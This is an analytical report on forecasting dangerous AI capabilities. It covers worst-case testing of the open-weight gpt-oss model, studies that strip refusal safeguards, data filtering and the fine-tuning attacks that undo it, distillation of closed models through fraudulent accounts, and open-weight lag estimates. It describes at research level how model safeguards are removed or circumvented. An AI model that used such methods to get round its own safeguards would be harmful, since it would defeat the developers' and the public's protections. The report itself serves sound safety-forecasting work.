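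OpenAI deliberately limited the review to proposals that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the elicitation or added tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 as adopted, and METR counts eight.

METR asked for extra checks on the test of finding errors in protocols. An earlier version of that test turned out to overstate what models could do, so OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. METR also asked for training data that more closely resembled the test, and OpenAI added protocols with deliberate mistakes. METR cared about this test because it was the only one of four biology measures on which o3 had not already surpassed the experts, so a model's classification could depend heavily on it.

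In one urgent request, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached High capability. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it has internal thresholds fixed in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can check that the modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they cannot check how far either model was from the High threshold.

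METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the one in the study. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. The budget B in a forecast should therefore cover any changes that well-funded people are likely to make to the model and then publish.

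### Techniques that arrive after the release

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to measure how much a new technique improves an existing model. They reviewed published improvements of five kinds: giving a model tools, prompting it better, building software around it, having it choose among several answers, and generating new training data. They measured each one in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the original training compute to get the same improvement. If a model trained with 10 units of compute performs as well with a new tool as a model trained with 50 units does without it, the gain is 5.

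Most of the surveyed techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning for these techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a fivefold gain is worth about a year of growth and a twentyfold gain about 22 months.

These figures are a guide to past gains, based on comparing other people's results rather than on new experiments. Each technique helped with some tasks more than others, so nobody can multiply the gains together to predict a total. The gpt-oss study also shows that familiar techniques can do very little for a particular model. In biology, OpenAI had many copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, but scores did not improve.

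More recent evidence still suggests that released models have unused ability. Casper and colleagues cite 2025 work in which training on a few examples, together with repeated rounds of reasoning, raised models' scores well above the advertised ones. They call the unused ability a "capability overhang" and say researchers do not understand it well for open-weight models.

Repeated attempts have also become cheaper. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) estimates that a cyber-range run of 100 million tokens costs, at advertised prices, about $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. At DeepSeek V4-Pro's price, 367 runs would cost about $440. OpenAI thought that hundreds of attempts might be practical for well-resourced attackers working in private, for example when searching published code for flaws. Attackers may no longer need many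 resources to do this. But anyone attacking a live system still risks being noticed.

Developers cannot test techniques that don't exist yet, but they could allow for them. For instance, they could record how much new techniques raised the scores of similar models over the previous year and add that increase to the best score from their own tests.

### What refusals hide as models grow

A developer that tests only the shipped model can also get the trend wrong. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after removing their safeguards. It covered Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

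They estimated each model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself by the share of openly dangerous requests it complied with. The safety gap is the difference between this estimate with safeguards and without them.

In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. As a rough illustration, if compliance rises from 5% to 95% at both sizes, accuracy multiplied by compliance rises from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest model, a gap of about 0.49, and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest, a gap of about 0.77.

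Much of the widening follows from how the gap is measured. When removing the safeguards raises compliance from almost nothing to almost everything, the gap nearly equals the model's accuracy, which is higher in larger models because they know more. The result is still useful to forecasters, because the safeguarded models' scores stayed roughly flat as the models grew. Someone who plotted only those scores would have seen no rise in danger, while the knowledge available to anyone who removed the safeguards kept increasing.

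Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two model families, both with fairly basic safeguards. Their measure is also an imperfect proxy, because a model may comply with a dangerous request but answer it badly. Some methods of removing safeguards made answers to harmless questions noticeably worse, although one barely affected them.

Developers can correct this error more easily than they can anticipate future techniques. They can remove a model's refusals before testing it, as OpenAI did. But Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published by mid-2025 and found no sign that any of them had tested its models this way.

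### A few weeks of testing against years of use

Evaluators have to finish their tests before release, but people who download a model can keep modifying it for as long as they like. Casper and colleagues point out that even one kind of fine-tuning can vary in its data, length, algorithm and settings, and that testing every combination would cost too much. Safeguards that withstand one form of tampering can fail against another. Users can also merge, compress or distil models, and researchers have studied these changes much less.

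Users could get a higher score than an evaluator just by making more attempts. Suppose that different ways of training a model produce scores that vary randomly along a bell curve, with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 5 points. An evaluator who tries 20 of them can expect a best score of about 49%, while users who try 1,000 can expect about 56%, even if none of them is more skilled than the evaluator. This calculation treats attempts as independent random draws. In practice, people copy one another, which makes a thousand attempts worth fewer than a thousand independent ones, and a good evaluator starts with the most promising methods.

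OpenAI also had advantages that few attackers shared in August 2025. It used its most effective reinforcement learning methods and unpublished biology datasets, and it used a stronger model to prepare some of the training material. Its estimate may well have been higher than anything an outsider could have achieved that month. But that advantage shrinks as methods spread and stronger models become available to help.

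Many users have also made models without safeguards, and thousands of these are on Hugging Face, though few of the people who made them are likely to be pursuing expert-level biology.

Tse and colleagues suggest allowing for the uncertainty in advance by treating an open-weight model as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower measured score than a closed-weight one. For example, a developer that would restrict a closed model scoring 40% on some test might withhold the weights of an open one scoring 30%. The 10-point margin is only illustrative, and developers have little evidence for choosing a real one.

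### Removing knowledge before training

Some researchers think developers can limit what others can make of released weights instead of trying to predict it. Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject in place, so an attacker only has to uncover it, whereas they would have to teach the subject to a model that never learned it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They searched the training data for terms linked to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two such terms, about 8% of the main dataset. In another version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

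The researchers measured the effect of filtering with questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also ran a version that did not show the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

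The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, but the models still scored well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid one of those safeguards but restored none of the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

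This filtering result is the best available evidence that a developer can make a released model's future more predictable. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, far less than the budget OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. The result shows that filtering makes cheap modifications less effective, but not what an attacker with a million dollars could do.

The filtered models could also use information they had not learned in training if someone supplied it at run time. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding a post-training safeguard prevented this, but none of the researchers' defences withstood supplied text combined with fine-tuning. They note that a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help. It is less clear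 whether a model that knows no virology can find the right passage among thousands. Human experts search their own subject better than novices do, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

### How well filtering has held up since

OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous material out of the model's training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After similar training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues take this to mean that the details of filtering matter. A large model may also learn most of what it needs about a subject from the half of the data that remains.

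Several later studies measured how much training it takes to undo the filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that gathers unwanted knowledge into one part of a model so that the developer can remove it. The resulting model needed about 92 million tokens of training on the removed subject to catch up with an unfiltered model, as did a strictly filtered model. A model that had supposedly unlearned the subject after its initial training needed only 13 million.

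In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing computing power by a factor of only about 30.

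Both effects grew with model size, which is promising for developers of frontier models. However, larger models also needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a proportion of their original training. A large filtered model may therefore start further behind an unfiltered one but still need relatively little fine-tuning to catch up.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them during training to push the model away from the subject. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each kind of model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

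| Weights in the model | Documents filtered | Words and phrases filtered | Unlearned after training | Filtered and suppressed during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the new method took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering documents alone. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used in that model's original training, and the attacks Glarou and Jaggi ran defeated every method in the table. They also warn that their results may not carry over to larger models or to truly hazardous subjects.

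These numbers differ greatly from the 300 million tokens that the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood, perhaps because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted an attack as successful when the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of a field long before it learns enough facts to answer such questions. The models, subjects and filters also differed, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how much training would restore a dangerous ability to a frontier model.

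An attacker who wants to undo data filtering also needs the data that was removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports tests on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data for a model with 3 billion weights. They later trained it on the withheld data, then fine-tuned both it and an unfiltered model on the same laboratory measurements, and found no measurable difference between the two. Without the withheld data, the same fine-tuning closed only part of the gap on viral proteins. Filtering is therefore likely to hold up better when the missing data is secret or hard to assemble than when anyone can download it.

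All of these methods may be poorly suited to cybersecurity. Casper and colleagues list it among the fields in which harmful and useful abilities are closely linked, since a defender has to understand how attacks work. The failures of gpt-oss also suggest that general skill at long tasks is an important part of hacking, and no developer wants to filter out that skill.

In the formula, filtering makes W(B) rise more slowly as B increases. This helps with forecasts about people with little money or expertise, who are also the most likely to depend on a model for specialist knowledge. It helps much less with forecasts about a well-funded group that has its own data.

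### Checking an estimate a year later

Comparing a developer's worst-case estimate from before a release with the most capable derivative a year later would directly test these forecasts. That could have been done for gpt-oss in August 2026, but no one appears to have published such a comparison for it or any other model.

An evaluator could fairly easily collect the strongest public derivatives, add the best current tools and repeat OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity tests. Testing the original weights with the new tools, and the derivatives with the old ones, would show how much of any improvement came from further training and how much from better software. The evaluator would also need some unpublished questions, because people who modify models often train them on public tests. OpenAI used several public biology benchmarks as training material.

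A high score would be easier to interpret than a low one. If a derivative clearly beat OpenAI's modified version, the original estimate was too low, and the difference would give other developers a first idea of how much margin to leave. If none did, OpenAI might have come close to the true maximum. But users might also have moved on to newer models and stopped trying to improve gpt-oss, or nobody might have shared the most dangerous version. To tell which explanation is right, the evaluator would have to spend heavily on fine-tuning the old weights again with 2026 methods.

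## Do copied designs and distillation make capabilities harder to predict?

OpenAI tested modified copies of gpt-oss, but the next dangerous model may come from a developer that trains its own. Few developers now start from scratch. They reuse published designs, follow one another's training methods and train on the outputs of one another's models. Any of these can make a developer's model more capable than its computing power would suggest.

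### What passes between developers

A neural network's architecture is the plan for how its units connect and how it processes each token. A developer that publishes weights has to publish the architecture too, because nobody can run the weights without it. DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) combined two ideas for saving computing power. It uses only a few of its many "experts", which are parts of the network, for each token, and it keeps a compressed record of the text it has already read. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (July 2025) used much the same architecture with more experts. Moonshot could therefore skip some of the trial and error that DeepSeek had gone through. This matters because AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out.

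Better architectures make training compute a less reliable warning sign, and publishing them spreads that effect to every developer. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's claim that changes in design, data and training made K3, its July 2026 model, improve about 2.5 times as much for a given amount of compute as its predecessor. An analyst who looked only at training compute would have missed a gain equal to a training run 2.5 times larger. Laws that set duties by training compute also miss such gains.

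A training recipe is the sequence of steps that turns a pre-trained network into a useful model. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later, DeepSeek published a recipe with R1. The model tries maths and programming problems several times each, a computer checks the answers, and training reinforces the attempts that do better than the rest. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect in a small model playing a number game, and Hugging Face began a public reconstruction called Open R1. The small model was far from dangerous, but these projects show how quickly other developers can start using a published recipe.

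A published recipe mainly makes forecasts based on benchmark trends less reliable. If ten developers read about a technique in the same paper, they may all improve within the same few months, in which case a trend line drawn through their earlier scores will be too low for every one of them. If each had to find the technique independently, the first to succeed would show forecasters what the other nine might do.

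Developers can reproduce a capability even when the original method is secret. Epoch AI notes that several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes using several times less training compute, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, seven months after its release. They all had limited public information to work from. Knowing that something is possible may be enough to make others put serious effort into it.

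Distillation lets a model score well without the training run such a score normally takes. The developer can train it on a stronger model's replies, or have the stronger model write practice tasks or grade answers. Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation originally meant only training a student model to learn the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible next word. Commercial services don't reveal enough for that, but anyone who has a teacher's weights can calculate the probabilities, so an open-weight teacher can give a student more information than a closed one.

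Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the clearest case. The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, aimed at coding and tool use. Anthropic argues that people who cannot see such campaigns wrongly take the resulting progress as evidence that US limits on chip exports are failing. Anthropic supports those limits, so it has an interest in this argument. Its point about forecasting is still sound, because a developer that reached a score through its own research is more likely to move past the frontier next year than one that reached it mostly through distillation.

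### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect, on which Toner's argument relies, is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, can achieve higher performance with the same budget.

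Suppose the cost of reaching some level of performance starts at $90 million and falls by two-thirds each year. A leading developer can spend $90 million on each training run, a smaller company $10 million and a research group $1 million.

| Year | Cost of the original level | Who can afford it | What the leader's $90 million buys, at year-0 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90 million | Leader | $90 million |
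| 1 | $30 million | Leader | $270 million |
| 2 | $10 million | Leader, smaller company | $810 million |
| 3 | $3.3 million | Leader, smaller company | $2.4 billion |
| 4 | $1.1 million | Leader, smaller company | $7.3 billion |
| 5 | $0.4 million | All three | $21.9 billion |

The third column shows the access effect and the last column the performance effect. When the smaller company reaches the original level in year 2, the leader is already training models that would have cost nine times as much at the start. The smaller company stays two years behind. In general, if the leader spends R times as much as a follower and costs fall by a factor of g each year, the lag is

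log R / log g years.

The lag here is log 9 / log 3, or two years. If costs fell ninefold a year instead of threefold, the lag would shrink to one year, even with the same ratio between the two budgets.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that the developers who spend most will usually encounter a dangerous capability first, so forecasters can use those developers' findings to anticipate what others will be able to do later. They add that a developer may overlook a capability if it doesn't test rigorously. Some dangerous tools also need little compute. An early version of AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3, and similar specialised models could help someone design a biological weapon.

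Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains and that developers can use only models they trained themselves. They then relax each assumption. Leaders have been raising their budgets. If the leader in the example doubles its spending every two years while the smaller company's spending stays constant, the leader spends 18 times as much after two years and the lag is about 2.6 years. Leaders also keep more of their methods secret than they once did, which lengthens the lag further. Publishing weights shortens the lag. If the leader releases its model in year 0, the smaller company and the research group also have the capability in year 0.

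Published designs and recipes give followers efficiency gains that only the leader would otherwise have. Distillation goes further by giving followers a saving that the leader cannot get, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. If distillation lets the smaller company do with $10 million what would otherwise take $50 million, R falls from 9 to 1.8 and the lag falls from two years to about six months. A forecaster who knew both budgets and how fast costs were falling, but not about the distillation, would expect the smaller company to reach the capability about 18 months later than it actually would.

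### How far distillation can close the gap

Whether a fivefold saving is realistic depends on what the student model has to learn. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on outputs from R1, and Epoch AI compares the results. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 83.9% on the MATH problem set, fairly close to R1's 97.3%. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, it scored 28.9% against R1's 79.8%. On graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, it scored 33.8%, little better than guessing, against R1's 71.5%. Anyone who had seen only the MATH scores would have greatly overrated this model. A student with 32 billion weights came much closer to R1 on all three tests.

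Epoch AI weighs such results against the difference in resources. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up. Inventing better methods probably favours the richer company, which can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Copying methods helps, but the richer company can copy too, and a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Only distillation clearly favours followers. Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute they need several-fold, but less than tenfold, across a broad range of skills, and by much more on narrow ones.

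Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy, and part of it comes from comparing how many weights or tokens different models needed, which does not translate neatly into compute. The lag formula gives a rough check on the "several times" estimate. With a tenfold difference in spending and costs falling threefold a year, followers should be about 2.1 years behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. To explain the difference, copying would have to cut followers' costs about sevenfold, which is in line with the estimate. But the agreement could be a coincidence, because costs may be falling faster than threefold a year, spending differs less between individual training runs than between whole budgets, and followers may do better on public benchmarks than on other work.

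Lambert is more sceptical about distillation. He guessed that each exchange in Anthropic's February account contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, for a total of 150 to 400 billion, mostly for MiniMax. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, a fully open American model, had about 20 billion. The data could therefore have noticeably improved MiniMax's post-training, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. He still doubted that distillation was crucial, because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts, not another model's.

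*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) supports him. The essay, from inside Zyphra, a company that itself distils other developers' models, describes distilled data as mostly a way to get a model started. It attributes the large gains to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. On this account, distillation saves a developer time, but the developer still needs chips and skilled staff, so those remain worth watching.

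Lambert wrote before the largest reported distillation campaign. ThePrint reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, over nine times the total it had announced in February for three companies. At Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange, that would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. The effect of a tenfold increase in data would probably be much less than tenfold, since many of the replies probably repeat one another.

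### The accusations of 2026 and the replies

The US government took up the complaint on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum accusing Chinese companies of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. Fudan University in Shanghai published a critical account that treats the memorandum as part of an escalating round of technology controls.

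The memorandum also claimed, importantly for forecasters, that distilled models appear to match the original on selected benchmarks but fall short of its full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently. His main example was the cybersecurity ability of Z.AI's GLM-5.1.

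The dispute over distillation intensified after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot tapped Anthropic’s Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). His post on X gave no details. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some of these pointed to K3's technical innovations. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also described distillation as common practice in both countries, according to a translation by Georgetown's CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

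In September, Anthropic disclosed in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that one case of illicit distillation had involved its Fable or Mythos models. It also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. Two months earlier, OpenAI's Dean Ball had doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. The two positions are compatible, because Moonshot may have distilled a great deal and still achieved most of K3's performance through its own work.

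The strongest official claim comes from NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies say Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train K3. They also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained from other companies' models. If the agencies are right about DeepSeek, many people who took that figure as evidence of how cheap frontier training had become were misled.

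The agencies publish little of their evidence, and part of their account cannot be right as written. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or mixed up the dates. Several companies with access to different records have made similar accusations, so large-scale distillation probably took place. How much it contributed to any particular model is much less certain.

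### Kimi K3's uneven scores

K3 looked close to the frontier when it appeared. It has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers in a blind comparison preferred it to every leading American model for building website interfaces. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) tallies the results Moonshot published on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, but CyberScoop quotes it as saying that K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

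A week later, two government institutes, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their two tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser and scores how far it gets from triggering a flaw towards taking control. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the scores: 32.2% for K3, 24.4% for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code, while the American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

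The other test was a cyber range modelled on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best two models finished in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to over 40%, so this test is weaker evidence than ExploitBench of how far behind K3 was.

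Someone who had judged K3's hacking ability by its general scores would therefore have overestimated it and raised a false alarm. They could miss a real danger by judging a model the same way if it were better at hacking than its general scores suggested.

The Decoder suggests that distillation produced the mismatch. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacking computer systems, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would collect plenty of material on programming, general knowledge and tool use, but little on building exploits. The institutes tested the American models with those filters off, which revealed skills that a distiller could hardly have copied. The institutes themselves did not explain the mismatch.

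That explanation fits the scores, but so do several others. The institutes stopped each attempt on the range after 100 million tokens, and a model that writes at great length may reach that limit while it is still making progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's longest tasks reliably only after AISI lifted a similar cap. The limit could explain part of K3's shortfall on the range, but it is a weaker explanation for ExploitBench, where K3 failed at the final stage on all 41 flaws. Rerunning K3 with several times the token budget would show how much the limit mattered.

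The institutes may also have gotten less out of K3 than a determined user could. Its weights were not yet public, and because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only a selection of their tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. AISI had said that its setup in earlier tests probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from each one, but a slight underestimate would not explain the gap between 76% and 32%. AISI planned to test K3 on its full set of tasks once the weights were released.

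Moonshot might have deliberately limited K3's ability to build exploits by leaving exploit development out of its training. It did not do so by teaching the model to refuse, since K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Moonshot could equally have given hacking a low priority for reasons unrelated to safety. If skill at building exploits comes mainly from reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, as Lambert's argument suggests, any company that had not built such tasks would be weak in this area, wherever it got the rest of its data. Moonshot had not disclosed its training data or methods at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether the weakness was deliberate.

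The choice of comparison also exaggerates the contrast. The institutes compared K3 with the American models that were best at hacking, which are not necessarily the ones it rivalled on general benchmarks. K3 could be level with one group and well behind the other without any special cause.

Distillation and uneven training by Moonshot itself are the two explanations that could account for most of the ExploitBench result. The published tests cannot separate them because both measure the ability to attack. A better experiment would compare K3 with Claude, its supposed teacher, on pairs of about equally hard tasks, one of a kind that Claude's closed service answers and one of a kind that it blocks. For example, finding and repairing a flaw could be paired with exploiting it. If distillation is responsible, K3 should be close to Claude on repairs and far behind on exploits. If K3 is weak on both,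 Moonshot probably did not train it much for security work.

One case already suggests that distillation may not leave a lasting gap. The American agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, yet by September Anthropic was warning that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. A company can apparently distill general ability from closed models and then train the blocked skills itself. A forecaster who assumed the filters would keep those skills out of open-weight models would have been wrong within a few months.

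K3's general strength also has more than one possible cause. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia GB300 chips, which US export rules cover. If that is true, some of the surprise came from computing power that outsiders had not counted. Avoiding that kind of surprise would take better information about chips, whereas hidden distillation calls for better information about training data.

### When copying helps the forecaster

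Copying can also make followers easier to predict, because the published work they reuse reveals part of their plans in advance. K3 used two architectural changes that Moonshot had publicly described before the release. Kimi Delta Attention reduces the memory and computation needed for long texts, and Attention Residuals lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. A careful reader of Moonshot's papers could have guessed that its next large model would use both changes and be cheaper to run on long tasks. That reader could not have learned from the papers how large K3 would be, when it would appear or how well it would hack.

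Followers who distil a closed model also reveal to its developer what they want to learn. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Someone with access to Anthropic's usage records could have predicted that MiniMax's next model would be better at coding and using tools, and roughly when it would arrive. So although distillation makes compute a weaker signal, it makes the closed developer's usage records a stronger one. Only the closed developer has those records, but it can share what it learns from them. Anthropic did not tell the public about the campaign until February 2026, though it says it shares technical indicators with other companies and the authorities.

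Records of this kind do not exist when a developer distills an open-weight model on its own machines. The American agencies list OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines also used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for its Inkling model. As open-weight models improve, developers need closed services less for training data, so the companies that run those services will see less of what those developers are preparing.

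A student model can overtake its teacher, so forecasters cannot treat the closed frontier as a ceiling for developers who distil. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert thinks much of the reason was good distillation from Opus. A student can also learn from several teachers and then improve through further training. The closed frontier is a good guide to what most followers will be able to do next, but a developer with strong reinforcement learning of its own could go past it.

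How much distillation affects prediction depends heavily on how much access leading developers give others to their models. Epoch AI notes that they could keep their most powerful models to themselves or limit them to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Followers would then have less to distil, and their own computing power would again be a better guide to when they will catch up. But fewer outsiders would know what the leading models can do.

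## How soon do open-weight models reach a capability, and how steady is the delay?

When a closed-weight model first shows a dangerous ability, defenders want to know how long they have before an open-weight model shows it too. Toner's plan to prepare during this lag depends on its length. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months, and much of that spread comes from how people calculate the lag.

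### How to calculate a lag

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and the release of the first closed-weight model that scored at least as high on the same test. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 152.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, was the first closed-weight model to score at least that high, with 153.1. GLM-5.2's lag is therefore 210 days, or 6.9 months.

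The gap in points is the difference between the best closed-weight and open-weight scores on one date. On 16 June the leading closed model on the index was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 162.5, so the gap was about 10.5 points. If Anthropic had released a model scoring 170 the next day, the gap would have grown to 18 points. The lag would have grown by only a day, because GLM-5.2 would still have matched what closed models could do in November. Someone who follows only the lag can therefore miss a capability jump at the frontier.

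To turn a gap into a rough lag, divide it by the speed at which the frontier is rising:

lag in years ≈ gap in points / points gained per year.

### Why eight points can mean four months or more than six

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had been an average of 8 points behind the frontier, and also that they had been four months behind. These figures look inconsistent, because Epoch AI's estimates of recent progress imply that the frontier takes more than six months to gain 8 points. An earlier estimate of about 15 points a year since April 2024 implies 6.4 months, and a newer one of 14 points a year since September 2024 implies 6.9.

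Most of the difference comes from near-ties. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. If the open-weight model beats the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up. If Epoch AI had instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would have been six months. The remaining difference is small and could easily arise because the frontier rises in steps when new models come out, whereas the formula assumes a straight line.

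Based on the scores, the shortest plausible lag is therefore four months, and the most likely lag is closer to six. A hospital or power company that would suffer badly from preparing too late should plan for four.

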